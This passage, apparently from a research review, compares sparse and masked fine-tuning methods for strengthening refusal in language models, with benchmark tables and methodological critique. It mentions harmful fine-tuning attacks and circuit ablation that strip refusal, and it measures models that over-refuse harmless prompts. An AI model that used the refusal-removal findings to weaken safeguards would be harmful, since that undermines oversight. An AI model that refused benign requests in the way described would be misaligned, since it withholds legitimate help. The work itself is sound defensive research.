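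Comparing whole subspaces can miss a small difference. Two 100-dimensional subspaces could share 99 directions, for an overlap of 0.99, and the remaining direction could still determine whether the model refuses. These results therefore do not contradict Arditi's finding that a single direction in the activations controls refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist in a given model, but dispute that they form a stable subspace that is specific to safety and can be protected without affecting anything else.

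The results also do not refute sparse masks. A mask of scattered weights can produce a full-rank change, which spreads over many directions and would not stand out in any of them. SafeEvo's masks are closer to what Ponkshe and colleagues tested, because keeping certain rows of a matrix is the same as keeping certain directions of its output, each with only one nonzero component. But the directions they tested came from alignment and safety updates, and those directions generally mix all the rows.

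They did not subtract utility directions either. Wei's group had done so when it stopped most refusals in Llama-2-7B-chat by removing a few directions from each matrix. The top directions of an alignment update are therefore a poor guide to what is specific to refusal, but a better choice of directions might still isolate much of it, at least in one version of one model.

### Sparse and unique are different claims

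Refusal is sparse if some small set of weights is enough to produce it, and unique if only one such set exists. If there are several, disabling one may not stop the model from refusing, because another can still produce the behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that refusal in different languages depends on shared weights. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) computed safety masks for several languages, each containing 20% of the weights. In Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, the masks for two languages shared between 50% and 91% of their weights, while a safety mask and a mask for harmless instructions shared about 36%. Random masks would share 20%. The weights that matter for safety in English are therefore largely the same as those that matter in Italian or Chinese, which helps explain why harmful fine-tuning in one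 language weakens refusals in others.

But when Poppi and colleagues froze the first set and repeated the harmful fine-tuning, the model still became unsafe, and they traced this to a second set of weights. The two sets had no weights in common, but this was inevitable because the researchers' score multiplies each weight's gradient by how far the weight moved, which is zero for a frozen weight. It is more informative that changes to the second set weakened safety about as much as changes to the first.

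This kind of alternative differs from the one in SafeEvo. Yu and colleagues switched off a circuit without further training, and the model stopped refusing. Poppi and colleagues trained the model further, and its behaviour changed by another route. Refusal in a finished model could therefore depend on a core that cannot be replaced while the weights stay fixed, even though further training can remove refusal without changing that core.

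## Training only selected weights to strengthen refusal

To add refusal to a model, developers need a set of weights that can learn to refuse while the rest of the model stays the same, but it doesn't have to be the only such set. Masked fine-tuning tests whether a given set can do this, and may also limit side effects.

### The training procedure

Masked fine-tuning adds a few steps to ordinary fine-tuning:

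1. Score the weights and fix the mask before training begins. Sorting billions of scores at once takes a great deal of memory, so Qi and colleagues estimate a cutoff from a 1% sample of each layer. They loosen it so that about 1.5 times too many weights pass, and sort only those.
2. Run harmful requests and their refusals through the whole model and compute the loss. The unselected weights take part as usual.
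3. Compute the gradient and set it to zero for every weight outside the mask.
4. Let the optimizer update the weights, then continue with the next batch.
5. After training, confirm that every weight outside the mask has exactly the same stored value as before.

Here is one update for four weights, two of them selected:

```
weight                          0.500    -0.200     0.800     0.100
gradient of the loss            2.000     3.000    -1.000     0.500
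mask                            1         0         1         0
masked gradient                 2.000     0        -1.000     0
new weight (step size 0.01)     0.480    -0.200     0.810     0.100
same, with weight decay 0.1     0.4795   -0.1998    0.8092    0.0999
```

The second weight has the steepest gradient, so moving it would lower the loss fastest, but it stays at −0.2.

The last line shows how the final check can fail. Many optimizers apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. AdamW does this separately from the gradient, so zeroing the gradient doesn't stop it. How much the weights shrink depends on the learning rate and the decay setting. Qi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.001, which would shrink a weight by two parts in 100 million per step, too little to change the stored value even in a 32-bit format. With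 a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, weights meant to stay frozen would lose 1% of their size in 1,000 steps. Changing the mask partway through training causes a similar problem, because AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients and continues to move a weight for a while after its gradient becomes zero.

In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) avoid both problems by freezing the original matrix W. They store the positions of the selected weights and the changes to them in a sparse matrix S, and the model computes with W + S. Weight decay then acts only on S.

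Even if every frozen weight passes the check, the frozen parts of the model can behave differently, because the mask doesn't keep their inputs fixed. For example, training that changes layer 10 also changes the inputs to a frozen matrix in layer 20.

### Masking the rows of a LoRA

A mask can also restrict LoRA, which would otherwise change every weight in a matrix. Yu and colleagues compute each MLP matrix as

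W + M B A

where M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each selected row and a 0 for every other row. With B = (2, −1, 3) and A = (0.1, 0.2), a rank-1 example looks like this:

```
     B A          row mask        M B A
 0.2    0.4          1          0.2    0.4
-0.1   -0.2          0          0      0
 0.3    0.6          1          0.3    0.6
```

Each row of the matrix produces one number of its output, so the second output is still the same function of its input. Weight decay does no harm here because the original weights are not trained, and the unselected rows of B start at zero and remain zero.

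Yu and colleagues report 28.3 million trainable parameters for Llama-3-8B, or 0.35% of the model, whatever the size of the mask. That figure includes all of B, but the mask selects only 10,376 of B's 1.05 million rows, so at most about 11.7 million of the parameters can affect the model. Nearly all of these are in A, which the selected rows share. The update is low-rank and also sparse, since it changes only the corresponding rows of the weight matrices. Those rows hold between 0.5% and 1.9% of the model's weights, depending on which matrices they come from.

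### Three ways to train safety neurons

Zhao and colleagues used a masked training method, SN-Tune, to strengthen the safety neurons they had found. They trained on only 50 refusals for one epoch (one pass through the data), with a learning rate of 0.000001. Two later groups reran SN-Tune as a baseline with their own settings. All three groups tested it on the base version of Llama-3-8B and got very different results.

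| Run by | Training | Attack success rate | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 50 examples, 1 epoch, rate 0.000001 | 100 → 13.5 | average accuracy 66.6 → 67.0 |
| Qi and colleagues | 800 examples, 100 steps, rate 0.00002 | 41.2 → 17.0 | none reported |
| Yu and colleagues | 16 epochs through LoRA, rate 0.0001 | 50.3 → 0.0 | over-refusal 0.8 → 86.4; GSM8K 50.3 → 31.5 |

The attack success rates are not comparable because the groups measured them differently. Zhao's group averaged over direct requests and three automated jailbreak methods, and used keyword matching in its earlier tests. The other two groups used HarmBench, with GPT-4o and Llama-Guard-3-8B as judges. But the side effects in the last row are too large to be explained by the choice of test. The model in that row refused 86.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so its perfect safety score is little evidence that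 it can recognise harm.

Zhao and colleagues had earlier trained the safety neurons of Llama-2-7B for ten epochs, which reduced both the attack success rate and accuracy on ordinary tasks to zero. Restricting training to about 0.5% of the weights therefore does not prevent side effects if training goes on too long.

However, the size of the update doesn't fully explain these results. Three epochs at a learning rate of 0.0000001 reduced Zhao's capability score to 6.8, while one epoch at 0.000001 left it intact at about 30. If the batch size was the same, the three epochs should have moved the weights about a third as far as the single epoch did. Repeating the same 50 examples may itself do damage, or the two tests may have differed in some other way.

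### Safety Enhancement Tuning

Qi and colleagues trained only the 1% of weights with the highest ESI, their estimate of how strongly a small change in a weight would affect safety. They call this Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET). They started from base models, and each run took 100 steps with eight examples per step.

The table gives percentage attack success rates after training on CB-Safety, a set of about 5,000 harmful requests with refusals. GPT-4o graded the responses as strictly as in Qi's noise test. In each cell, the first number is for HarmBench and the second is for the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak. SafeLoRA is a version of LoRA that keeps updates close to the difference between a company's safety-trained model and its base model.

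| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4, 77.2 | 55.1, 67.6 | 41.2, 62.5 |
| Random 1% of weights | 61.2, 64.8 | 46.2, 59.1 | 32.7, 55.1 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 31.8, 49.6 | 23.4, 41.6 | 18.4, 38.6 |
| SN-Tune, 1% | 29.7, 47.5 | 21.8, 39.9 | 17.0, 36.9 |
| SafeLoRA, rank 64 | 25.4, 43.1 | 17.9, 33.8 | 13.6, 30.9 |
| SET, 1% | 7.2, 20.1 | 4.1, 10.1 | 5.2, 14.3 |
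| Full fine-tuning | 6.0, 18.7 | 2.9, 8.9 | 4.0, 12.9 |

SET came close to full fine-tuning and did far better than the other restricted methods. It also outperformed those methods on a second dataset, R1-Safety, whose answers include reasoning about why a request is harmful, with HarmBench rates of 20.3, 7.4 and 7.4. For the CB-Safety runs, the HarmBench rates are somewhat higher in the paper's text than in its table (9.1 instead of 5.2 for Llama, and 10.1 instead of 4.1 for the larger Qwen), but SET stays well ahead of random selection with either set of figures.

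The gap between SET and full fine-tuning is between 1.2 and 1.6 points in all 12 comparisons across both datasets, which is surprisingly consistent. HarmBench has 400 prompts in this test, so chance alone should make a rate near 7% vary by more than a point from run to run. A replication with several seeds would show how reliable the small gap is.

There is less evidence on side effects. Qi and colleagues report that SET kept scores in mathematics, general knowledge and coding almost unchanged, while full fine-tuning lowered them. But they measured this on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, not on the base models in the table. They did not measure over-refusal, so a model that learned to refuse too much could have produced the same attack success rates.

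### Learning rates and random masks

The random mask did badly in this comparison, but its learning rate may have been too low. AdamW moves each selected weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, regardless of gradient size. Over Qi's 100 steps, with a learning rate that declines towards zero, each weight moves about 0.001 in total. If the weights chosen by ESI have gradients five times as large as those of randomly chosen weights, the same movement lowers the loss five times as much, and the random mask would need a learning rate about five times higher to lower the loss equally.

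Xu and Zhang trained random subsets of the weights in the query and value matrices of OPT models on 11 language tasks, searching for the best learning rate for every method. In the 13-billion-parameter model, training 0.1% of the weights gave an average score of 75.8, the same as LoRA and full fine-tuning, and training 0.001% still gave 75.2. The sparsest subsets worked best with learning rates as high as 0.1, at which the other methods diverged.

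Their explanation is based on the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below a limit that shrinks as the maximum curvature increases. Freezing most weights removes many of the directions in which the loss curves steeply, so training can remain stable with larger steps. Larger steps are also necessary because, with fewer weights being trained, each has to change more to produce the same change in the output.

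Random masks also look competitive in other work on ordinary tasks. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) cites an experiment in which a random mask beat LoRA on mathematical reasoning. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) found that random masks did better than masks of the largest weights when training BERT, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences. Scores such as Wanda and SNIP favour large weights, so they may select weights that are important to the current model but are poor choices for further training. The same paper found that the best learning rate was 0.001 for a mask of small weights and 0.0003 for a mask of weights with large gradients, and that training with the second mask diverged at the higher rate. Using one learning rate to compare masks can therefore favour some of them over others.

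*SliceFine* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why random masks should work. If a task depends about equally on all parts of a matrix, a random mask covers as much of what matters for the task as any other mask of the same size. That condition probably doesn't hold for refusal, because in Qi's noise test a few weights affected safety far more than most. Training with a random mask might still strengthen refusal at a higher learning rate, but at equal rates it starts at a disadvantage.

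### Safety Circuit Alignment

Yu and colleagues trained for much longer, which gave training with random masks more time to match the results of training with selected ones. They extracted a refusal circuit from each model before any safety training, then trained only the rows in that circuit, using the masked LoRA described above. They call this method Safety Circuit Alignment (SCA) and ran it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals and, separately, with DPO on pairs of safe and harmful answers.

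The ordinary LoRA in their comparison trains all attention and MLP matrices. The random mask selects as many MLP rows as the circuit. The first number in each cell below is the attack success rate on 159 HarmBench prompts, as judged by Llama-Guard-3-8B. The second is the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that the model refused, according to a phrase-based classifier.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
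|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3, 0.8 | 34.0, 5.2 | 39.6, 0.8 |
| SFT, LoRA | 17.0, 18.8 | 0.6, 28.4 | 0.6, 7.6 |
| SFT, random mask | 18.9, 2.8 | 20.8, 5.6 | 9.4, 5.2 |
| SFT, SN-Tune | 0.0, 86.4 | 4.4, 42.0 | 5.0, 25.6 |
| SFT, circuit | 5.7, 1.6 | 6.9, 6.8 | 2.5, 5.6 |
| DPO, LoRA | 17.0, 2.8 | 0.0, 34.8 | 16.4, 4.8 |
| DPO, random mask | 6.9, 3.6 | 0.0, 8.0 | 37.7, 2.0 |
| DPO, circuit | 0.6, 3.2 | 0.0, 17.6 | 7.5, 5.6 |

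Circuit training made all three models much safer and usually added little over-refusal. It also preserved the models' abilities. On GSM8K, no circuit-trained model lost more than 1.5 points, whereas Llama lost 4.6 points with supervised LoRA and 18.8 with SN-Tune.

Most of these results come from single runs, but Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison between circuits and random masks with four training seeds.

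| Model | Circuit | Random mask |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.48 ± 3.27 | 20.28 ± 6.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.32 ± 5.51 | 19.81 ± 3.43 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.35 ± 2.44 | 12.58 ± 7.00 |

The reported confidence intervals exclude zero for all three differences, but they come from resampling the prompts and leave out most of the variation between training runs. Calculated roughly from the standard deviations, the difference is 4.3 standard errors for Llama, 2.6 for Qwen and just under 2 for Mistral. With only four seeds, the Mistral result could be due to chance.

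Yu and colleagues also tried 18 random masks on Llama. The best of them still had an attack success rate of 11.3%, compared with 8.8% for the worst circuit run, so the circuit's advantage does not depend on one unlucky random mask. However, the Llama circuit run used a batch size of 16 instead of the standard 4, and a checkpoint from after training had levelled off. The paper doesn't make clear whether the random masks were treated the same way. The size of the advantage also depends on the test. On AdvBench, the supervised random mask brought Llama's attack success rate down to 3.3%, not far from the circuit's 1.5% and well below LoRA's 12.5%.

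With DPO, the random masks gave mixed results. On Llama, the random mask beat full LoRA. On Qwen, both reduced successful attacks to zero, and the random mask caused less over-refusal than either LoRA or the circuit. On Mistral, the random mask had almost no effect, with only three fewer successful attacks out of 159 than before training. Yu and colleagues had halved the learning rate for DPO on Mistral. If refusal behaves like the tasks that Xu and Zhang studied, a lower rate would hurt a random mask more than the other methods, so the poor result may be partly due to the learning rate and not only to the choice of weights.

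### Harmful prompts that look harmless

XSTest also includes 200 unsafe prompts that resemble its safe ones. They test whether a model can tell safe requests from unsafe ones in less obvious cases. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that got a response Llama-Guard classified as unsafe.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 61.5 | 66.0 |
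| SFT, LoRA | 50.5 | 30.5 | 40.0 |
| SFT, circuit | 62.0 | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| DPO, LoRA | 53.0 | 1.0 | 26.5 |
| DPO, circuit | 48.5 | 36.0 | 21.5 |

Supervised circuit training cut Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench from 50.3% to 5.7%, but on these prompts it prevented only five unsafe responses out of 200. LoRA prevented 28, but it also made the model refuse 45 more of the 250 safe prompts. The circuit's very low over-refusal on Llama is less impressive than the first table suggests, because training hardly changed the model's behaviour near the boundary in either direction.

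The Qwen results support circuit training more strongly. With supervised training, the circuit prevented 28 unsafe responses and caused 4 extra refusals of safe prompts, while LoRA prevented 62 and caused 58. Which is preferable depends on how bad each kind of error is, but the circuit clearly separated safe and unsafe prompts better. On Mistral, the two methods separated them about equally well. After DPO on Llama and Mistral, the circuits also prevented slightly more unsafe responses than LoRA, with nearly the same over-refusal. Yu and colleagues don't report how the random masks handled the unsafe prompts, so it is unclear whether the better separation on Qwen is specific to the circuit or would occur with any sparse update.

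### NeST

A mask can be much sparser still. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, select neurons in the gate and up matrices of each MLP and train them in groups. They record each neuron's strongest activation on every prompt in a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and train a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart. A neuron is selected if its weight in the probe is positive and more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. Neurons that respond to similar prompts form a cluster, and all the neurons in a cluster receive the same update:

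new weights of a neuron = old weights + update of its cluster

This sharing reduces the number of trained values to 0.4 million on average. Behrouzi and colleagues had to train 5.3 million when they gave every neuron its own update. The shared updates can still alter 5.3 million weights, but that is only about 0.07% of the average model in their test.

The researchers trained ten instruction-tuned models on 20,000 examples, half of them direct harmful requests with refusals and half harmless questions with answers. The training data contained no jailbreaks, and they tested the models on 1,000 of these from WildJailbreak. They counted an attack as successful if the judge, Qwen3Guard, labelled the response unsafe and the response contained no explicit refusal. The second column shows the results with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge.

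| Training | Qwen3Guard | Llama-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 17.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| SN-Tune | 50.4 | 11.2 |
| NeST | 1.1 | 3.9 |

NeST scores far better than LoRA under the first judge, but only half a point better under the second. Their results also differ on whether SN-Tune made the models safer or less safe. Still, NeST scores close to full fine-tuning under both judges, which is good evidence that training a very small share of the weights can teach models to refuse jailbreaks.

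The results provide less evidence about whether these particular neurons are special, because the comparison did not include randomly chosen neurons. Selecting fewer neurons made the method somewhat weaker. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations increased the attack success rate to 3.7% by the first judge, and lowering the threshold to two reduced the rate to 0.5%. One would expect this if training more neurons simply gives the model more capacity to learn.

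NeST also lowered average accuracy from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC, a set of science questions, and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU, but by less than a point on GSM8K. Behrouzi and colleagues report an over-refusal rate of 0.9%, but the 500 harmless prompts in that test came from the same collection as the harmless training examples. The prompts are reasoning questions, which a model is unlikely to mistake for harmful requests, so XSTest would be a much harder test.

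### The choice of weights or a smaller update

In Yu's supervised runs on Llama, over-refusal fell from 18.8% with LoRA to 2.8% with a random mask and 1.6% with the circuit. On Qwen and Mistral, the random masks caused slightly less over-refusal than the circuits. Choosing the right weights therefore seems to have done little to prevent over-refusal, but it did lower the attack success rate, at least on Llama and probably on Qwen.

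The random masks may have caused fewer side effects because the models learned less. Qwen still had an attack success rate of 20.8% with a random mask, compared with 0.6% with LoRA. If Yu and colleagues had stopped the LoRA run when it reached 20.8%, it might also have had low over-refusal. A fair comparison would train each method at several learning rates, save checkpoints along the way, and compare over-refusal at equal attack success rates. None of these groups did this or reported how far the weights moved in total.

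There is a theoretical reason to expect fewer side effects from small updates. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) uses row masks on LoRA and analyses a single step of size η in a direction d. If g is the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks and H its curvature, that loss changes by approximately

η (g · d) + ½ η² (d · H d)

If the step is at right angles to g, the first term is zero, so the safety gain is proportional to η while the harm to other abilities is proportional to η². The argument is sound for small steps, but it gives little reason to prefer carefully chosen neurons, because a model that has trained for a long time on ordinary text should have a small g, and the first term would then be small for almost any mask. The second term grows as training continues, which fits the collapse that Zhao's group saw after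 ten epochs.

Some experiments suggest that different selections of weights can strengthen refusal. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) changes selected neurons by a direct calculation instead of training. When the researchers replaced their selection with neurons chosen by a probe, the edit still made Llama-3.2-1B substantially safer. In contrast, in *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks* (2026), Shi, Jin and colleagues report "interference neurons" that limit safety gains when training includes them indiscriminately. They reached safe response rates above 90% by tuning only neurons they had linked to specific attacks. Both findings can be true if many sets of weights can learn refusal but including certain weights reduces the safety gains.

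The largest contrast in Yu's results is between SN-Tune and the circuit, although the two masks are similar in size. On Llama, SN-Tune trained 11,219 rows and columns, or about 0.6% of the model's weights. It used the same data, rank and learning rate as the circuit but caused 86.4% over-refusal, compared with 1.6% for the circuit. One difference is that 70% of SN-Tune's selection was in attention, while the circuit and the random masks contained only MLP rows. Ordinary LoRA, which also trained attention, caused the second-most over-refusal in the supervised runs. Attention heads may help a model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so retraining them on refusals could blur that distinction.

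If so, the benefit that Yu and colleagues attribute to sparse updates may come partly from leaving the attention weights unchanged. The DPO results suggest this isn't the full explanation, since LoRA trained attention there too and Llama refused only 2.8% of the safe prompts. Two more runs would do much to settle the question: an unmasked LoRA on only the MLP matrices, and a random mask over the attention matrices.

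## Adding refusal for one category of harm

A developer may want a model to refuse one kind of request and still answer the rest. A bank, for example, might want its assistant to decline legal questions that a general chatbot would answer. Kasliwal and colleagues designed C-ΔΘ for such cases. The method produces a separate edit to the weights for each category of request.

### How C-ΔΘ makes an edit

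The method needs prompts from the category, a list of more than 100 refusing openers, such as "I must politely decline", and a similar list of complying openers, such as "Sure! Allow me to". It has four steps:

1. Score every MLP output channel (one of the numbers that an MLP adds to the residual stream) with EAP-IG, which compares the model's run on a prompt plus a refusing opener with its run on the same prompt plus a complying one.
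2. Select the top 15% or 20% of channels across all layers. Only the weights that produce those channels may change, which at 20% is about 4.5% of Llama-3.1-8B.
3. Fine-tune two copies of the model within this mask. One copy learns to begin its answers with the refusing openers, and the other with the complying ones.
4. Subtract the second copy from the first and add the difference to the original model, multiplied by a strength α:

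new weight = original weight + α × (weight in refusing copy − weight in complying copy)

EAP-IG estimates what would happen if one channel took its value from the complying run while the rest of the refusing run stayed the same. Let a_r and a_c be the channel's values in the refusing and complying runs, and let D be the KL divergence between the refusing run's prediction and the altered one. Then, roughly,

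score = | (a_c − a_r) × average of ∂D/∂a along the path from one run to the other |

If the channel has the values 0.2 and 0.7 and the gradients at three points on the path are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Averaging the gradients is essential because at the refusing run D is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero for every channel.

The subtraction in step 4 removes changes that both copies share. Suppose a weight of 0.50 rises to 0.53 in the refusing copy and falls to 0.49 in the complying copy. The difference is 0.04, so with a strength of 0.7 the new weight is 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.528. A weight that rises from 0.20 to 0.22 in both copies stays at 0.20 in the edited model. That rise may have come from both copies learning to produce short stock phrases, which has nothing to do with refusing.

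The scoring formula and both fine-tunes use no harmless prompts or prompts from other categories, so these steps don't train the edit to preserve the model's responses to other requests. The edit can preserve them only if the model already processes those requests differently, or if the strength is low enough.

### The 30 settings

Kasliwal and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on five categories: crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content. They used 500 test prompts for each category and a further 500 harmless prompts to measure over-refusal. A response counted as a refusal if either a small classifier or a Llama-3.1-8B judge labelled it as one.

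Any method of this kind can produce more refusals if its strength is high enough, so the researchers tuned the methods to refuse similar shares of the category's prompts and then compared over-refusal. On Gemma-3-4B, C-ΔΘ refused 90.8% of the crime prompts, and activation steering, which adds a refusal direction to the residual stream as the model runs, refused 90.2%. But activation steering also refused 68.0% of the harmless prompts, compared with 2.8% for C-ΔΘ.

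The table covers the two models that Kasliwal and colleagues studied most closely. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of the category's prompts refused. The edit without a mask could change all the MLP output weights. The reversed mask selects the lowest-scoring channels instead of the highest.

| Model and category | Unedited | Edit without mask | C-ΔΘ | Reversed mask |
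|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, crime | 1.2, 42.2 | 15.4, 86.0 | 2.6, 83.6 | 1.2, 65.0 |
| hate | 1.4, 61.8 | 0.8, 79.6 | 1.0, 83.6 | 1.0, 74.6 |
| health | 1.2, 12.2 | 13.8, 49.2 | 10.8, 51.4 | 0.8, 19.0 |
| legal | 1.2, 4.4 | 7.6, 46.8 | 6.2, 42.6 | 1.6, 18.8 |
| sexual | 1.2, 8.4 | 3.8, 63.6 | 7.2, 63.8 | 1.8, 46.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, crime | 0.4, 34.8 | 3.0, 83.0 | 2.8, 90.8 | 2.8, 79.8 |
| hate | 0.4, 64.6 | 1.0, 85.0 | 1.2, 91.0 | 0.6, 87.0 |
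| health | 0.4, 4.6 | 12.4, 52.4 | 9.6, 52.2 | 26.4, 62.6 |
| legal | 0.4, 1.0 | 6.4, 34.0 | 11.2, 36.8 | 8.2, 27.2 |
| sexual | 0.4, 8.0 | 3.4, 75.0 | 3.2, 74.2 | 3.2, 70.6 |

The first row shows the mask's best result. Both edits refused nearly the same share of crime prompts, but the unmasked edit also refused 77 of the 500 harmless prompts, compared with 13 for the masked edit. In other cases the mask often helped little or not at all. For sexual content, it nearly doubled over-refusal on Llama-3.1-8B with no gain in refusals of harmful prompts, and it made little difference on Gemma-3-4B. The masked edit refused fewer harmless prompts than the unmasked edit on all six models for crime and on five for health, but it refused more on at least four models for both hate and legal requests.

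Health and legal requests were also the hardest to make any model refuse. With C-ΔΘ, refusal rates ranged from 14.2% to 66.4% for health and from 26.0% to 65.0% for legal. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute this to the models representing these categories with less distinct boundaries. A simpler reason may be that some of the prompts are harmless. Few people would object to "Write three words on feeling unwell today", one of the health examples. Models have little existing tendency to refuse such a prompt, so the edit has little to strengthen, and in a general chatbot refusing it would count as an error.

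### What the mask adds

Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the gap in the first row to the choice of channels, but the two edits were also trained differently. By the paper's figures, the masked copies were trained directly on the weights for about 700 updates, while the unmasked copies were trained through a rank-32 LoRA for about 25,000. The longer training alone could have made the unmasked copies more likely to refuse requests of any kind.

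The choice of strength may also have favoured C-ΔΘ. The researchers chose its strength to get the most refusals within a limit on over-refusal, but chose the baseline's only to match the refusals. This matters because over-refusal can rise suddenly with strength. In one sweep on Gemma-3-4B, which applied the same kind of edit through LoRAs on all the attention and MLP matrices, raising the strength from 1.0 to 1.5 increased over-refusal for the sexual category from 3.6% to 32.2%. The researchers reported the higher strength as the main result and concluded that this unrestricted edit was worse everywhere. But at strength 1.0, the unrestricted edit produced refusals on 83.0% of the sexual prompts, compared with 74.2% for C-ΔΘ at nearly the same over-refusal. C-ΔΘ was clearly better for crime (90.8% against 83.6%).

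The reversed mask is a cleaner control because those runs used the same data, training settings and strength. On Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring channels produced 20 percentage points more refusals on average than the lowest-scoring ones. On Gemma-3-4B, the average gap was under 4 points, and for health the lowest-scoring channels produced more refusals and much more over-refusal. Even on Llama, the reversed mask usually caused less over-refusal too, so a higher strength might have closed part of the gap. The control is good evidence that the high-scoring channels in Llama have more influence on refusal, but weaker evidence that they are more selective.

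All the results come from a single random seed, which is a concern because one model's results differed between two experiments. In the main results, the crime edit made Llama-3.2-3B refuse 67.0% of crime prompts and 10.8% of harmless ones. In a later experiment on combining edits, the crime edit for the same model produced refusal rates of 81.2% and 1.4%. The paper does not explain the difference, which is as large as most of the gaps between methods.

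### Two meanings of "selective"

An edit can be selective by not adding refusals for harmless prompts or by not adding them for other categories of harm. C-ΔΘ often achieves the first, at least for ordinary requests unrelated to the target category. Kasliwal and colleagues did not use XSTest or a similar set of harmless prompts that look harmful, so their results reveal little about how an edited model would respond to a novelist who asks for help with a heist scene.

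The edits largely lack the second kind of selectivity. The crime edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 84.5% to 100% on HarmBench, which covers many kinds of harm, and from 32.0% to 83.8% on the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak. The edit for sexual content raised the WildJailbreak rate to 92.4%. The table shows results by topic on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, as the percentage that Gemma-3-4B refused after each edit. Some groups also include neighbouring topics. For example, tax evasion is grouped with legal requests.

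| Version of the model | Crime requests | Hate requests | Health requests | Legal requests | Sexual requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 63.9 | 65.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| Crime edit | 92.8 | 92.5 | 60.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Hate edit | 85.0 | 83.8 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 92.5 |
| Health edit | 93.9 | 91.2 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 95.0 |
| Legal edit | 85.6 | 86.2 | 50.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Sexual edit | 92.2 | 93.8 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 97.5 |

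The matching edit worked best only for sexual content. The crime edit raised refusals of legal requests to 95%, compared with 75% for the legal edit. The health column is probably based on only ten prompts, and the edits differ in strength, so small differences mean little. But the edits evidently strengthen refusal of unsafe requests in general.

This spillover is welcome if the aim is a safer model, but it would be a problem for a bank that wants its model to refuse to give legal advice and still answer questions about health insurance. Kasliwal and colleagues did not test each edit on the other categories in their test set, which would have shown how serious the problem is.

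The masks for different categories also overlap heavily. On Llama-3.1-8B, two masks that each select 20% of the channels have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.571, so they share about 73% of their channels. Two random masks of that size would share 20%, an overlap of 0.11. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that refusal of all five kinds of request depends on mostly the same channels. Some of the overlap could come from the method, because the scores measure the response to lists of openers that were the same for every category.

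Shared channels are a natural explanation for the spillover, but the training data could cause it without them, since all five edits teach the same refusal phrases. The researchers ran these wider tests only on the unedited models and C-ΔΘ, not on the unmasked edit, so the results don't show whether the mask reduced the spillover, increased it or had no effect.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found a similar overlap among the weights that help a model write harmful answers, rather than those that help it refuse. They used a signed version of SNIP, which separates weights that promote an answer from those that suppress it, and spared weights that matter for ordinary tasks. Deleting about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks. Deleting weights selected with examples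 from one category, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers in unrelated categories, such as hate speech. Deleting random weights of similar size did not have this effect.

This mask made the models more cautious with harmless requests, and they refused ordinary questions about finance more often. It was thousands of times smaller than the masks in C-ΔΘ, so sparsity alone evidently does not confine an edit's effects to the target category.

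### Utility and combined edits

C-ΔΘ had little effect on knowledge and mathematics. On Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU stayed within about a point of the original 63.1 and GSM8K within 1.2 points of 84.4. Scores on IFEval, which tests the ability to follow precise instructions, fell more, from 73.9 before editing to 73.0 after the crime edit, 68.9 after the health and legal edits, and 65.4 after the sexual-content edit. On Gemma-2-9B, the sexual-content edit raised MMLU from 33.4 to 41.0. An edit that teaches refusal phrases is very unlikely to have added knowledge, so the gain probably reflects a change in how the model formats its answers.

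Kasliwal and colleagues cover several categories by averaging edits. When they combine two edits, a channel that both change gets the average of the two changes, and a channel that only one changes gets half of that change, since the other edit's change there is zero.

| Model and edits | Harmless prompts refused | Category prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, crime alone | 1.4 | 81.2 |
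| Llama-3.2-3B, hate alone | 2.6 | 88.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, crime and hate | 0.8 | crime 80.6, hate 82.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, sexual alone | 6.4 | 88.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, health alone | 6.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, sexual and health | 1.6 | sexual 82.2, health 39.6 |

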